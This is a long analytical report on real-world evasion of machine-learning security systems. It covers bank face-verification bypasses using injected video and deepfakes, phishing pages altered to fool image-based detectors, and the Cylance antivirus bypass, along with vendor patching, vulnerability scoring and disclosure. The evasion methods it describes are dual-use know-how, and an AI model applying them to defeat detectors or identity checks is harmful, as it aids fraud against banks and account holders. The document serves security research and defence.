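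Báo Công Thành Phố Hồ Chí Minh's *Truy tận gốc tool "bẻ” xác thực sinh trắc học* (2026) describes an underground market in which different people write the tools, collect the accounts, distribute both, and use them. Each may live in a different province and know only part of the network. This division of labor lets people with little technical skill defeat a bank's face check and makes it harder for police to find the person who understands the method.

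The market extends beyond Vietnam. Chongluadao reports that dozens of Telegram groups sell such tools, and Index.vn notes that sellers claim to get customers past the checks of companies including the crypto exchange Binance and the Spanish bank BBVA. Police and court findings about suppliers are more reliable than these advertisements, because sellers benefit from naming famous targets. In addition to the Hanoi charges, BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes convictions in Guangzhou, China, for selling personal information that let customers create fake face-verification videos.

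CafeF's *Bắt đối tượng Nguyễn Tiến Đạt (SN 2004)* reports that the authorities advised banks to add detection of simulated cameras. According to FPT IS's *Facial biometrics in the AI era*, the central bank's Circular 77 already required stricter control of customers' devices from 1 March 2026, so banking apps refuse to run on phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. The Hanoi thefts began six days after the rule took effect. The banks may not have finished the change, or the software may have hidden the phone's alterations from the app.

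### A video call in Spain

Spanish police reported a case in August 2026 that combined both kinds of attack. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) describes the arrest of a man in Murcia accused of impersonating more than 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates, which he could have used to sign documents in their names. The certificate company checked applicants by video call. Police say the man held forged identity cards up to his webcam and used lighting to imitate their holograms, which is a presentation attack on the document check. They say software also replaced his face in the video with the one on the card, so the company received an altered signal.

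During one call the software briefly failed and exposed his real face. Fraudsters can check a prepared recording, like the Shanghai group's, for such errors before using it, but software that alters a live call has to work continuously. The live method does, however, let the impostor respond to unexpected requests.

The company had already noticed and reported a series of suspicious requests. Police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, so the case is weaker evidence against the check than 38 successful bypasses would be.

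### What has been proved

Most of the accounts come from police at the time of an arrest, before any court had tested them.

| Case | False input | Sum | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from 2018 | Animated portraits in place of the camera's signal | 500 million yuan in false invoices | Two people convicted |
| Hong Kong, 2023 | Faces altered to match stolen cards | One loan of about $8,937 | Six arrests |
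| Hong Kong, 2024–25 | Card portraits altered to match the fraudsters | About HK$220,000 in loans and cards | 23 arrests; government states that the checks were passed |
| Thai Binh, 2024–25 | AI videos of hired account holders | Over 1 trillion dong laundered | 21 people charged |
| Hanoi, March 2026 | Bypass software on prepared devices | Over 14 billion dong stolen | Nine people charged |
| Thanh Hoa, 2025–26 | Stored portraits in place of the camera's signal | Billions of dong in profit | Eight people charged |
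| Murcia, 2026 | Altered face in a video call, forged cards | None reported | One arrest; successes unknown |

An arrest does not establish who committed a crime, but it can still be good evidence that a check failed. In Hong Kong, the government's statement to the legislature confirms that the 19 accounts existed, whether or not a court convicts the people accused of opening them. The reports are weaker evidence of how the checks were bypassed, because officers may have relied on a suspect's explanation or a seller's advertisement.

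Claims that these cases were the first of their kind deserve little weight because they conflict. Police in both Thai Binh and Ninh Binh described the use of AI against biometric checks as a first for Vietnam. The Hanoi police newspaper called the software case the country's first in one article and the city's first in another.

### Why these crimes leave records

When a fake face passes a check, a real person ends up with an account, loan or payment in their name. They have a reason to complain and can often prove they were elsewhere. By contrast, the owner of a computer infected by altered malware may never learn that a detector had examined the file.

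Investigators then trace the criminals through the money. In Hanoi, a bank reported the 16 victims, and police followed the payments before they found the software's sellers online. In Murcia, investigators traced the suspect's communications and payments to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, with most of the lines registered under stolen identities. Authorities also publicise such cases to warn the public, as the Hongkou prosecutors did. The publicity benefits the police too, and a deputy minister sent the Hanoi force a letter of praise.

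Complaints alone don't establish how a face check failed. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing woman who lost 430,000 yuan ($60,680) in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move money to a new account at the Bank of Communications, and scammers soon emptied it. She said facial recognition should have protected the transfer. The criminals may have faked her face, but a victim following a caller's instructions may also scan her own face without understanding why.

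There is also less evidence where nobody has a reason to complain. The hired account holders in Vietnam lost nothing, and police in Thai Binh found them through a gambling website. Laundering with willing account holders may therefore be more common than it appears from the number of cases.

### Sellers' figures and official figures

Companies that sell face verification publish estimates of how quickly attacks are growing, such as one from iProov, cited by Index.vn, on attacks that spoof the camera. A supplier can observe attempts that police never hear about, but it also sells the protection and sees only its own customers' traffic. An increase in detected attacks may partly reflect more customers or a better detector. Sellers' accounts of single cases have a similar weakness. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* reports a claim by the founder of Cyberette, not a court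 finding, that a fraudster used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

Official figures rarely count this crime separately, so they do not show how common it is. The Hong Kong Government told legislators that police keep no breakdown of how fraudsters misuse identities. VietNamNet (2026) reports 959 online fraud cases of all kinds in Vietnam in the first half of 2026, with losses of about 1.5 trillion dong ($57 million). The Hanoi thefts account for about 1% of those losses.

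Totals for "deepfake fraud" can overstate how often face verification is bypassed, since many deepfakes are never checked by a detector. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes a US indictment over calls in which criminals allegedly imitated chief executives and persuaded employees to transfer money. The criminals did not need to defeat any biometric system. The article also notes that in November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned financial institutions about deepfakes in identity fraud. The warning does not measure how often face checks fail.

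### What the records leave out

Calculating a check's failure rate requires the number of impostors it accepted and the number who tried. The later Hong Kong case provides both, but only for one group across seven companies, so it doesn't give the rate for any single product. The Murcia report gives the number of attempts but not how many succeeded, and the Hanoi reports give the number of victims but leave out failed attempts. Groups that always failed or were never caught have left almost no record.

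The reports on these cases also do not identify the face-verification product. Police name at most the bank, which may license its liveness check from a supplier. Without the product's name and version, nobody outside the investigation can retest it, as SE Labs did with Cylance's, or learn whether the supplier has fixed it. The omission matters more because many apps can share one liveness model, as Sun and colleagues found.

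Investigators sometimes share more in private than they publish. After the Hanoi thefts, banks wrote to the police for details of the method, and nearly 400 officials and bank managers attended a briefing. Companies abroad that use the same supplier have only the press reports, which do not name the supplier.

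## How often attacks on detection models are reported

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve stealing a model, fooling it with altered inputs or poisoning its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues, who quote this forecast, searched for recorded attacks in August 2022 and found very few. Face fraud is reported more often because its victims complain and police can follow the money. For other detectors, the evidence on frequency comes from public registers, a study of one phishing filter's logs and a few surveys of practitioners.

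### One bypass in three registers

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by an adversarial example, meaning an input altered to make a model err.

The search probably missed some cases, since a journalist writing about scammers who got past a filter is unlikely to use either phrase. But the database also includes demonstrations, such as Skylight Cyber's own article about the Cylance bypass. AVID (2023) has an entry for the same bypass, labelled as a case study from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Adding up the three registers' totals would therefore count this demonstration, which took two researchers a week, three times.

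At least seven ATLAS cases concern products already described:

| Case in ATLAS | Who carried it out | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus | Outside researchers | Exercise |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Outside researchers | Exercise |
| Kaspersky's malware model | The vendor | Exercise |
| Palo Alto Networks' traffic detector | The vendor | Exercise |
| Detector of machine-generated domain names | Palo Alto Networks | Exercise |
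| Commercial phishing detector | Unknown attackers | Incident |
| Shanghai tax office's face check | Fraudsters | Incident |

Exercises belong in such a catalogue if its purpose is to warn defenders. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) proposed a shared catalogue of this type and asked researchers to register each new attack they published. The five exercises and two incidents therefore reflect who submits cases more than what attackers do. The Shanghai incident was an injection attack. The other incident is listed in PromptRiskDB, which copied it from ATLAS, as *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*. Apruzzese and colleagues appear to have found this case themselves, and its single entry covers 100 phishing pages.

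### Phishing pages in one company's logs

Because the database held so little, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a large, unnamed security company whether it encountered adversarial examples. The company's phishing detector combined several image models, which identified logos, compared a page's appearance with that of genuine sites, and looked for login forms. The system blocked or allowed most pages automatically and sent uncertain cases to human analysts.

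The researchers used the July 2022 logs for the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped at 100 candidates, after viewing 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 they viewed had confused the detector because they differed from its training data in ordinary ways, for example by showing a company's new logo.

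The researchers then worked out what had confused the detector in the 100 candidates. Many pages combined several changes, so the counts add up to 147.

| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
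| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Several of these changes interfere with the software that reads text from pictures. If the company's name is part of a blurred or cropped logo, the software misreads it, and the detector may not recognise which company the page imitates. Phishers have used such tricks for decades.

None of the eleven changes requires knowledge of the model. A phisher only has to guess that a filter looks for the company's name and logo. Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that somebody had used gradients to tune a blur or a background, since the finished page might look the same. They considered it unlikely because guessing takes less effort, and noted that only the attacker could know for certain.

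The attackers also had little chance to learn from the detector. To see whether it had flagged a page, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for the company to add it to a blocklist.

### Nine thousand uncertain pages

The researchers found 100 candidate attacks in 4,600 of the 9,174 uncertain pages in the logs, or about 2.2%. At that rate, all 9,174 would contain roughly 200. If the detector analysed at least 200,000 pages that month, those 200 would be at most about 0.1% of the total.

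This estimate leaves out the most successful evasions. Phishing pages that the detector confidently rated harmless never entered the analysts' queue, so the researchers never saw them. The 100 pages had only partly evaded the detector, which gave them uncertain scores.

Two later papers give a much higher figure for the same month. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) cites the study as evidence that a security company had over 9,000 "evasions" in a month. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports over 9,000 false negatives, meaning malicious pages that a detector fails to flag. Apruzzese co-wrote both papers and the original study, but the original study described the 9,174 pages only as uncertain.

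There is some reason to call the queued phishing pages misses. Draganovic and colleagues report that a similar detector, at a company they call "Sigma", did not block uncertain pages while they waited for an analyst, so users could still open them. By that standard, every phishing page in the queue had got through for a while. But most of the pages the researchers examined had confused the detector without any sign of a trick aimed at it. The full 9,000 is about 45 times the number of attacks on the model that the researchers' count implies for the whole queue.

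### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft asked staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity, which attack on machine learning would harm their organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples, the category that includes evasion. (Each organisation could choose one attack, but the published answers add up to 29.) The researchers measured fears and readiness, but gave no figure for attacks that the organisations had experienced.

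The answers suggest that many of the 28 respondents would not have recognised an attack on their models. Only five had a working knowledge of such attacks, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to protect their models. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous survey that asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented an AI system in their work. Respondents reported evasion and poisoning, but less often than ordinary security incidents such as the theft of computing resources. Grosse and colleagues describe their estimate of real incidents not covered by the media as the first to be published. They also cite 15 earlier interviews in which Bieringer and colleagues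 found evidence of rudimentary attacks.

Survey participants often confused security with safety, so some may have counted an ordinary malfunction as an attack. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the topic or considered it irrelevant to their field. Leaving them out probably raised the share of participants who had experienced an attack. Another person declined because of confidentiality, which could have lowered it.

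The survey is also too broad to show how often attackers target security products. Only about 15 participants worked for IT security organisations, slightly fewer than in healthcare, the largest group. Even if one in ten security companies had experienced an attack, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 21% of the time. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random.

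### Simpler methods already work

Few attacks may be reported because attackers don't need to study a model. If blurring a logo is enough, they have no reason to spend weeks on gradient-based attacks. The phishing pages support this explanation directly, because real attackers made them. The ransomware operator whose laboratory Sophos discovered also tested finished malware against whole products.

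The phishing track of the 2021 MLSEC contest provides more evidence, although the contestants were not criminals. The models returned exact scores, so contestants had good reason to attack the models themselves. The winning team wrote that it had considered copying the models but dropped the idea to save queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both the winners and the third-placed contestant relied on knowledge of web pages. The third-placed contestant worked alone and had got every page past every model by the twelfth day.

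Vendors have used the same reasoning to decide what to defend against. In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of Sophos' AI team, started a discussion on Twitter about why resistance to adversarial examples was not among the team's first priorities. Konstantin Berlin, the team's head, argued that detection already missed many attacks of more common kinds. He thought that calculating an evasive change took much less effort than building a tool that produces varied malware with no shared trait that vendors could recognise it by. Berlin bet that if somebody used most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the attacker to rewrite the tool.

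The Cylance bypass had the weakness Berlin described, because each file carried the same block of text. But Berlin gave no measurements to support his bet, and his company sells the product. Battista Biggio, who had helped test altered ransomware on VirusTotal, replied that his work was meant to expose insecure designs, not to defeat a complete antivirus. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the two sides had different attackers in mind. A criminal who sends malware to a million people gives the vendor many chances to notice a pattern, while a spy who needs to infect only one computer may finish before anyone looks.

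Evasion can also make a phishing page less convincing. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to two groups of 235 people and asked which pages were genuine. One group saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other saw pages altered to evade a detector, some made by the researchers and some by real attackers, taken from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Participants recognised the attackers' pages as fake more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary pages came from an older collection and the attackers' pages imitated only eight of the 15 companies in the study.

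The researchers altered phishing pages in four ways. Three kinds of altered page were about as convincing as ordinary phishing, and only those with added typing errors were clearly easier to recognize. Phishers could therefore have evaded the researchers' detector without losing victims. Some phishers may use crude tricks because they lack the skill for better ones. If so, easy-to-use tools could change what they do.

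### Attacks that look like ordinary misses

A second possibility is that attackers do fool models deliberately, but nobody can tell these cases from ordinary misses. Analysts have to make sure the detector catches the next copy, and they can do that without knowing why it missed the first.

The case study shows that crude evasion can go unidentified. The 100 pages sat in a queue of uncertain results, which the company used to improve its detector, until the researchers sorted them by cause. If other companies do not sort their misses by cause, the registers will contain few such cases, however common they are.

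There is no comparable evidence that attackers have secretly used knowledge of a model. Such evidence would be hard to obtain because, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on machine-learning systems or see what was happening inside those systems during operation. The researchers recommended that developers run the attacks they fear on their own systems and check that the attacks show up in the logs. Even good logs would not record an attacker's tests on a private copy of an on-device model.

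In September 2019, Skylight Cyber published the text that had fooled Cylance's antivirus, so any criminal could have used it. Malware with this text appended would be easy to recognise afterwards, but NIST wrote that no attacks in the wild had resulted. This suggests that criminals don't quietly adopt every published bypass, though they may still use private ones.

Repetition has made the lack of evidence look better established than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, who are more cautious. On a slide from a 2023 presentation, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". On their poster, they call for forensic research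 on adversarial examples so that investigators could tell whether attackers do.

### Attacks that companies keep to themselves

The third explanation is that companies notice attacks on their models and do not publish them. Both groups of researchers who obtained real evasive pages depended on a vendor's cooperation, and neither named the vendor. Draganovic and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before "Sigma" gave them hundreds of phishing pages that its detector had been uncertain about. The pages had reached users, and analysts had confirmed they were phishing. The company therefore had detailed records of its detector's failures that outsiders would not normally see.

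Respondents to an anonymous questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues reported incidents that had not appeared in the media, which also suggests that attacks are underreported. Some vendors restrict what others may publish, through licences that forbid testers to name the products they compare.

Security companies often publish reports on what attackers do, as Sophos and Cisco's Talos did in 2026, because the reports advertise their expertise. They have much less reason to describe an attack that defeated their own product, so published cases are likely to overrepresent failed attacks.

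Secrecy is a weaker explanation for a lack of reports when attacks are large. Vendors share malware through services such as VirusTotal, and a competitor that found thousands of files altered to fool one product would benefit from announcing it. A company could more easily keep quiet about a few targeted attacks that only its own analysts had seen. Some companies also agree to disclosure. Apruzzese and colleagues, for example, were able to put screenshots of all 100 evasive pages online.

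### Data that would separate the explanations

Vendors hold much of the data needed to measure how common these attacks are. A vendor could randomly sample malicious files that its detector had rated harmless, including those with very low scores. It would have to find these files through an independent source, such as customer reports or break-in investigations, because files that the detector confidently rates harmless don't enter its review queue. Analysts could then remove parts of each file that have no function, such as text the program never uses, and score it again. If the score rose above the detection threshold, the removed parts had helped the file evade detection.

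That alone would not prove intent, since many detectors react to almost any change. The analysts would have to make similar changes to ordinary malware for comparison. They could also test the original file on other companies' products. A change that helps against only one detector suggests that the author tested against it or studied its model, while a change that helps against many is consistent with a general trick.

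The sample would not have to be large. If analysts examined 300 randomly chosen misses and found no deliberate evasion, they could be about 95% confident that such evasion accounted for less than 1% of all misses. They could count only the evasion they recognised, so they should first test themselves on files that colleagues had altered.

Records of private testing would show how much attackers know about a model. A cloud service can look for accounts that submit long series of nearly identical files before one of them appears in an attack. Testing on an offline copy leaves no such trace, so investigators would have to examine computers seized from criminals or exposed by a mistake, as in the Sophos case. Extracted models or substitute detectors on those computers would be strong evidence of attacks aimed at models. If investigators found only copies of complete products, that would suggest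 simpler methods are enough.

A neutral organisation could measure how much goes unpublished by collecting incidents from vendors in confidence and comparing the total with the number made public. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested giving flaws in machine-learning systems identification numbers and severity scores, as the industry does for ordinary software flaws. The identification numbers would stop the same case being counted several times. Vendors would have to trust that a report would not damage them. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend a "just culture" for researchers who publish their code, in which people expect mistakes and look for the causes instead of assigning blame. The same principle could make it easier for a vendor to admit that a criminal had fooled its detector.

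## How vendors handled disclosed bypasses

Once researchers publish a bypass, the vendor has to respond publicly, and outsiders can compare the promised fix with the flaw. Cylance, which issued a patch within days, has the best-documented response. Google and Proofpoint reacted quite differently to the published attacks on Chrome's phishing filter and Proofpoint's email filter.

### Cylance's first two weeks

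Ashkenazy and Zini published their article on 18 July 2019. Cylance later said it learned of the flaw that same day, so it had no chance to prepare a fix before publication. BlackBerry Cylance (2019), as the company was called after BlackBerry bought it, confirmed the problem and promised an automatic hotfix (a small, urgent update) "to all customers running current versions", but did not mention customers on older versions.

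By Sunday, 21 July, the company had fixed its cloud-based scoring, in which its own servers rate a file. The new agent, the program on the customer's computer, was still a few days away. Ashkenazy and Zini had attacked the scorer inside the agent, not the one in the cloud. The cloud fix would have protected a computer only if the agent asked the cloud about a file and accepted its answer over the local score, and the company did not explain in its announcement when this happened.

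The CERT Coordination Center also dated the patch to 21 July. It expected any product that had connected to Cylance's services since then to have applied the patch silently, which would spare customers work but give them no sign of whether they had it. This is hard to reconcile with a new agent that had not yet been released, since a computer that connected on 21 July and then went offline would probably have kept the old agent. Dell's release notes for August 2019 list a fix for the local scoring engine, which suggests that the second half of the repair reached Dell's customers only then.

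AVID lists both CylancePROTECT and Cylance Smart Antivirus, the edition for home users, as affected by the bypass. BlackBerry's announcements about the bypass name only CylancePROTECT, so home users could not tell from them whether their edition had the same fault or had received the same fix.

### The three-part repair

One of the three changes BlackBerry described was to the parser, which now checks for manipulated features and keeps them from affecting the score. The company did not explain how the parser recognises manipulation. It might, for example, ignore text in parts of a file that Windows never loads. That would have made the video game text useless without penalising installers, which often store data there.

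The second change was a check in the model for features that "become proportionally overweight". BlackBerry gave no formula, but a simple version would cap the share of the evidence that one kind of feature may supply. Suppose the evidence of malice in a file adds up to 10, and no kind of feature may supply more than half of the total. Strings can then count for at most 10 in the file's favour, which only cancels the evidence against it. An attacker who gets 6 from strings and 6 from another kind of feature stays under the cap and outweighs the evidence of malice by 2. The check would force attackers to manipulate a second kind of feature, and manipulating most of Cylance's other features took work specific to each program.

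BlackBerry also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. This is the most dependable of the changes, because attackers gain nothing by manipulating a feature the model no longer uses. But those features had presumably also helped the model recognise legitimate software, and Ashkenazy had predicted that removing the bias towards games might bring back false positives. BlackBerry published no detection or false-positive rates from before and after the repair, so outsiders cannot tell how the repair affected either.

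### "Fully remediated"

Cylance said in a statement in the CERT Coordination Center's notice of 1 August that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. The centre wrote in the same notice that it did "not expect an easy solution". Both can be right, because Cylance was referring to the published bypass and the centre to the underlying weakness.

The CERT Coordination Center accepted that the patch should stop the published strings and make similar bypasses harder to find, but said it was unclear whether the patch protected against all similarly easy methods. It therefore advised customers to install the patch and also check incoming files at another layer, such as a web proxy or email server. It reported no test of the patched product.

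At BlackBerry's request, SE Labs altered widespread malware from several families and ran it against the latest, patched version of CylancePROTECT. BlackBerry Cylance announced that the testers used the researchers' techniques and others that attackers could be expected to try, and that the product detected every variation. SE Labs had also done a commissioned test for Cylance before the bypass.

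The announcement omits the number of altered files. If SE Labs altered 30 files and the product caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. If it caught all of 1,000 files, the rate would be below about 0.3%. The announcement also omits results for clean files, which matter because a product can catch every altered file by flagging too much, as the winning detector in the 2021 MLSEC contest apparently did.

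The meaning of "the same techniques" matters even more. If SE Labs added the old text to new files, it was testing a model that no longer used those features, so a good result was almost certain. Searching the new scorer for fresh weaknesses, as Ashkenazy and Zini had done with the old one, would have tested the centre's doubt directly. BlackBerry's description mentions changes to files but no such search, though the unnamed additional techniques might have included one. This evidence supports "fully remediated" for the published bypass but not for the weakness.

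### Google and the three Chrome studies

The Chrome studies led to no such public exchange. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues mention reporting their findings to Google before publication or receiving a reply. Lei and colleagues write that new rules or retraining might make such filters more resilient "following disclosure of our findings", which may refer only to the publication of their paper. Google may have received and answered reports privately.

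The filter's rule set was apparently unchanged in 2020. In 2023, Miao and colleagues reported with some surprise that the method published in 2016 still worked against the rule-based model then in Chrome, about seven years later. Cylance, by contrast, fixed its cloud scoring in three days.

Google could deliver a repair by updating the model in Chrome. Liang and colleagues describe how the browser periodically fetches an updated model from Google's servers, and Lei and colleagues write that Google regularly updates the weights. But one of the attacks by Lei and colleagues succeeded on every page without using the weights, so Google would also have had to change the rules.

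Google may have had good reasons to leave them alone. Its lists and servers also catch phishing pages, and Miao and colleagues cite more than 3.5 million warnings a week from Google's protection as a whole in July 2022. If few phishers studied the small model in the browser, work on the lists may have protected more people. None of the three studies reports Google's reasons.

Google added the image model, though Miao and colleagues do not say whether the earlier attack prompted it. The model followed the main recommendation of Liang and colleagues, which was to use a deep neural network for filters that run on the user's device. They argued that nobody could work backwards through millions of connections to find out which parts of a page to change, and that such a network would be naturally robust. Liang then took part in the 2023 study, which used gradients to get every test page past such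 a network. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which changes to make, even if a person could not work them out by reading the model.

When Google's own researchers attacked the file sorter in Gmail, Google deployed the defence they developed. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, were outsiders and could not retrain Chrome's filter, so they tested their proposal to remove weak rules by setting those rules' values to zero in their own copy. A vendor still has to check whether such a change works in the real product.

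### Proofpoint's returned scores

Proofpoint disputed that the copied scores were very useful to an attacker, but it published an advisory and a fix. The process was slower than Cylance's. Pearce and Landers presented their attack in September 2019, and the flaw's public entry followed on 30 March 2020, according to *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a page from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

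The fix was also easier to check than Cylance's, because a customer can send an email to a non-existent address at their own company and see whether the bounced message has scores in its headers. However, anyone who had already trained a copy of the model could keep it.

### Numbers for flaws in models

The security industry tracks software flaws by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that vendors, customers and scanning tools can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, assigned *CVE-2019-20634* to the Proofpoint flaw. The Cylance notice lists no CVE number, but the security company Positive Technologies gave the bypass its own number in *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019).

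The databases also classify each flaw by type and score its severity from 0 to 10. OpenCVE's catalogue page *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists the type of Proofpoint's flaw.

| Flaw | Number | Type of fault | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | VU#489481, from the CERT Coordination Center | Common weakness of machine learning | Left blank |
| Cylance bypass | PT-2019-3396, from Positive Technologies | Insufficient input validation | 7.6 (high) |
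| Proofpoint's exposed scores | CVE-2019-20634, from MITRE | Incorrect comparison | 4.3 (medium) or 3.7 (low), depending on the version of the scale |

The vulnerability types fit these bypasses badly. "Incorrect comparison" normally describes a program that compares two values wrongly, for example by checking only part of a password. The problem with Proofpoint's filter was that strangers could read its scores, not that it compared values wrongly. "Insufficient input validation" suits Cylance somewhat better, because its parser counted text that had no function in the program. But validation usually means rejecting malformed input, and the altered files were valid Windows programs.

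A more serious problem with the severity scores is that they depend on how much damage is assumed. The scale measures how far an attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. Positive Technologies assumed a complete loss of all three, as though the attacker had taken over the computer. The same formula would have given 2.6 for a partial loss of integrity alone, and zero if a missed file counted as no loss. The company also rated the attack as highly complex, while the CERT Coordination Center thought unskilled attackers could carry it out. A customer who sorts updates by severity could have put this one near the top of the list or ignored it, depending on the assumed loss.

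CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described the bypass differently in two versions of *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). The email version, sent on 2 August, warned that an attacker could "take control of an affected system". The archived web version warns that an attacker "could bypass Cylance antivirus detection". The second wording is accurate, and the first was probably a stock phrase for software flaws. The bypass made it easier for malware that could take control of a computer to get past the antivirus, but did not itself give an attacker control.

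### Whether a model's weakness is a vulnerability

There is a reasonable case against calling such weaknesses vulnerabilities. Every detector misses some malware, and Cylance's software calculated its scores as programmed. If each miss counted as a vulnerability, the register would need a numbered entry for every new piece of malware that got past a product.

The Cylance bypass was more than a single missed detection. One block of text worked on most files, a person with no knowledge of the malware could add it, and the vendor could mitigate it. It would be sensible to assign vulnerability numbers to methods that anyone can reuse on many inputs, and to handle single missed files through ordinary product updates.

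By that rule, the Cylance bypass has a stronger claim to a CVE number than the Proofpoint flaw, but only the Proofpoint flaw has one. This may be because the CVE system has handled information leaks for decades, while a learned bias is a less familiar kind of flaw. Or, since MITRE and its partners assign numbers on request, perhaps nobody asked for one for Cylance. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

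A vulnerability number would be less useful for a machine-learning model than for ordinary software, where customers normally compare the version they run with the versions an entry lists as affected. The Proofpoint entry gives a date instead, covering the product up to 8 September 2019, in the month of the presentation. The Positive Technologies entry for Cylance, last updated on the day of the cloud fix, lists no repaired version.

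### Patching a learned bias

Cylance's bias toward games was spread over a model with about 1.9 million numbers, none of them wrong by itself, so BlackBerry could not fix it the way a programmer fixes an ordinary bug, by replacing the faulty instructions and showing that the new ones are correct. BlackBerry could screen the input, limit the influence of some features or stop using them. Each of these changes would alter what the next attacker had to get past, but would not prove that no similar text could work.

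BlackBerry acknowledged that its "living models" need "periodic retraining and field servicing" and that attackers would keep searching for new weaknesses. The CERT Coordination Center suspected that the general vulnerability of such models had led the company to write this. The description is honest but hard to reconcile with "fully remediated", because later retraining could reintroduce the preference for games or create a new one.

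"Patched" therefore means less for a model than for other software. It can mean that one version caught a particular set of altered files on a particular date. To make the claim useful, a vendor would have to publish the size and composition of that set and test against it again after every retraining. Miao and colleagues similarly consider a one-time solution impossible and advise against using fixed weights for long.

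### What researchers owe a vendor

Skylight Cyber published without telling Cylance first. Loeb criticised this, explaining that researchers usually warn a vendor to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, such as betting on a fall in the vendor's share price. BlackBerry thanked researchers who "responsibly disclose vulnerabilities" and encouraged them to contact it directly, apparently as a polite complaint. SecurityWeek noted that Skylight Cyber had withheld some details to prevent abuse but had given the vendor no chance to release a patch.

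In Krebs on Security's *Beware of Security by Press Release* (2017), the security journalist Brian Krebs described a familiar cycle. A security firm announces a major flaw in a competitor's product, the trade press repeats the claim without waiting for a response, and the surprised vendor then shows that the problem is much less serious. His example was a DirectDefense report about a Carbon Black product. BlackBerry's reply to Skylight Cyber followed this pattern in insisting that the bypass was not universal, but the main claim held up because BlackBerry confirmed the flaw.

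The argument for publishing at once is that a vendor can never completely fix this kind of weakness, so a researcher who waits for a complete fix will never publish. Integris quotes a statement, apparently from the researchers, that they also wanted to show how a model can become part of the "attack surface", the parts of a system open to attack. Customers who rely on one model need to know this even if the vendor has fixed the disclosed bypass.

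The researchers should still have given Cylance notice. Cylance fixed its cloud scoring within three days and promised that the new agent would follow a few days later. A few weeks' notice would have been little trouble for the researchers and would have let customers receive the repair before the method became public. A fixed deadline would have kept Cylance from delaying publication indefinitely.

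Withholding details of a bypass helps less than it seems to. Liang and colleagues left out sensitive steps, did not name the data they used to guess Chrome's hashed features, and referred to the features by pseudonyms. Four years later, Lei and colleagues recovered more of the features with their own data. Miao and colleagues also omitted sensitive details but published a dataset.

How long researchers should withhold the details of a bypass depends on the vendor. Skylight Cyber published its bypass text in September 2019, about two months after the patch, when it should no longer have worked on an updated CylancePROTECT. The Chrome researchers had no patch to wait for, and the first study's method still worked seven years later. Miao and colleagues point out that other browsers built on Chromium may have the same weakness, so a warning to Google alone might not reach everyone who needs it.

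## Which design changes the evidence supports

BlackBerry's repair stopped the published text from fooling Cylance's model, but the company could not rule out that other text would work. A vendor can prevent this kind of attack by building the model so that added content never makes a file look safer. It can also leave the model alone and, for example, add other detectors or reveal less to attackers. Each change has drawbacks, though researchers have measured only some of them.

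### Monotonic models

In a monotonic model, raising the value of a feature can raise a file's score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. If f is the score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and no feature of file y is lower than the same feature of file x, then:

f(x) ≤ f(y)

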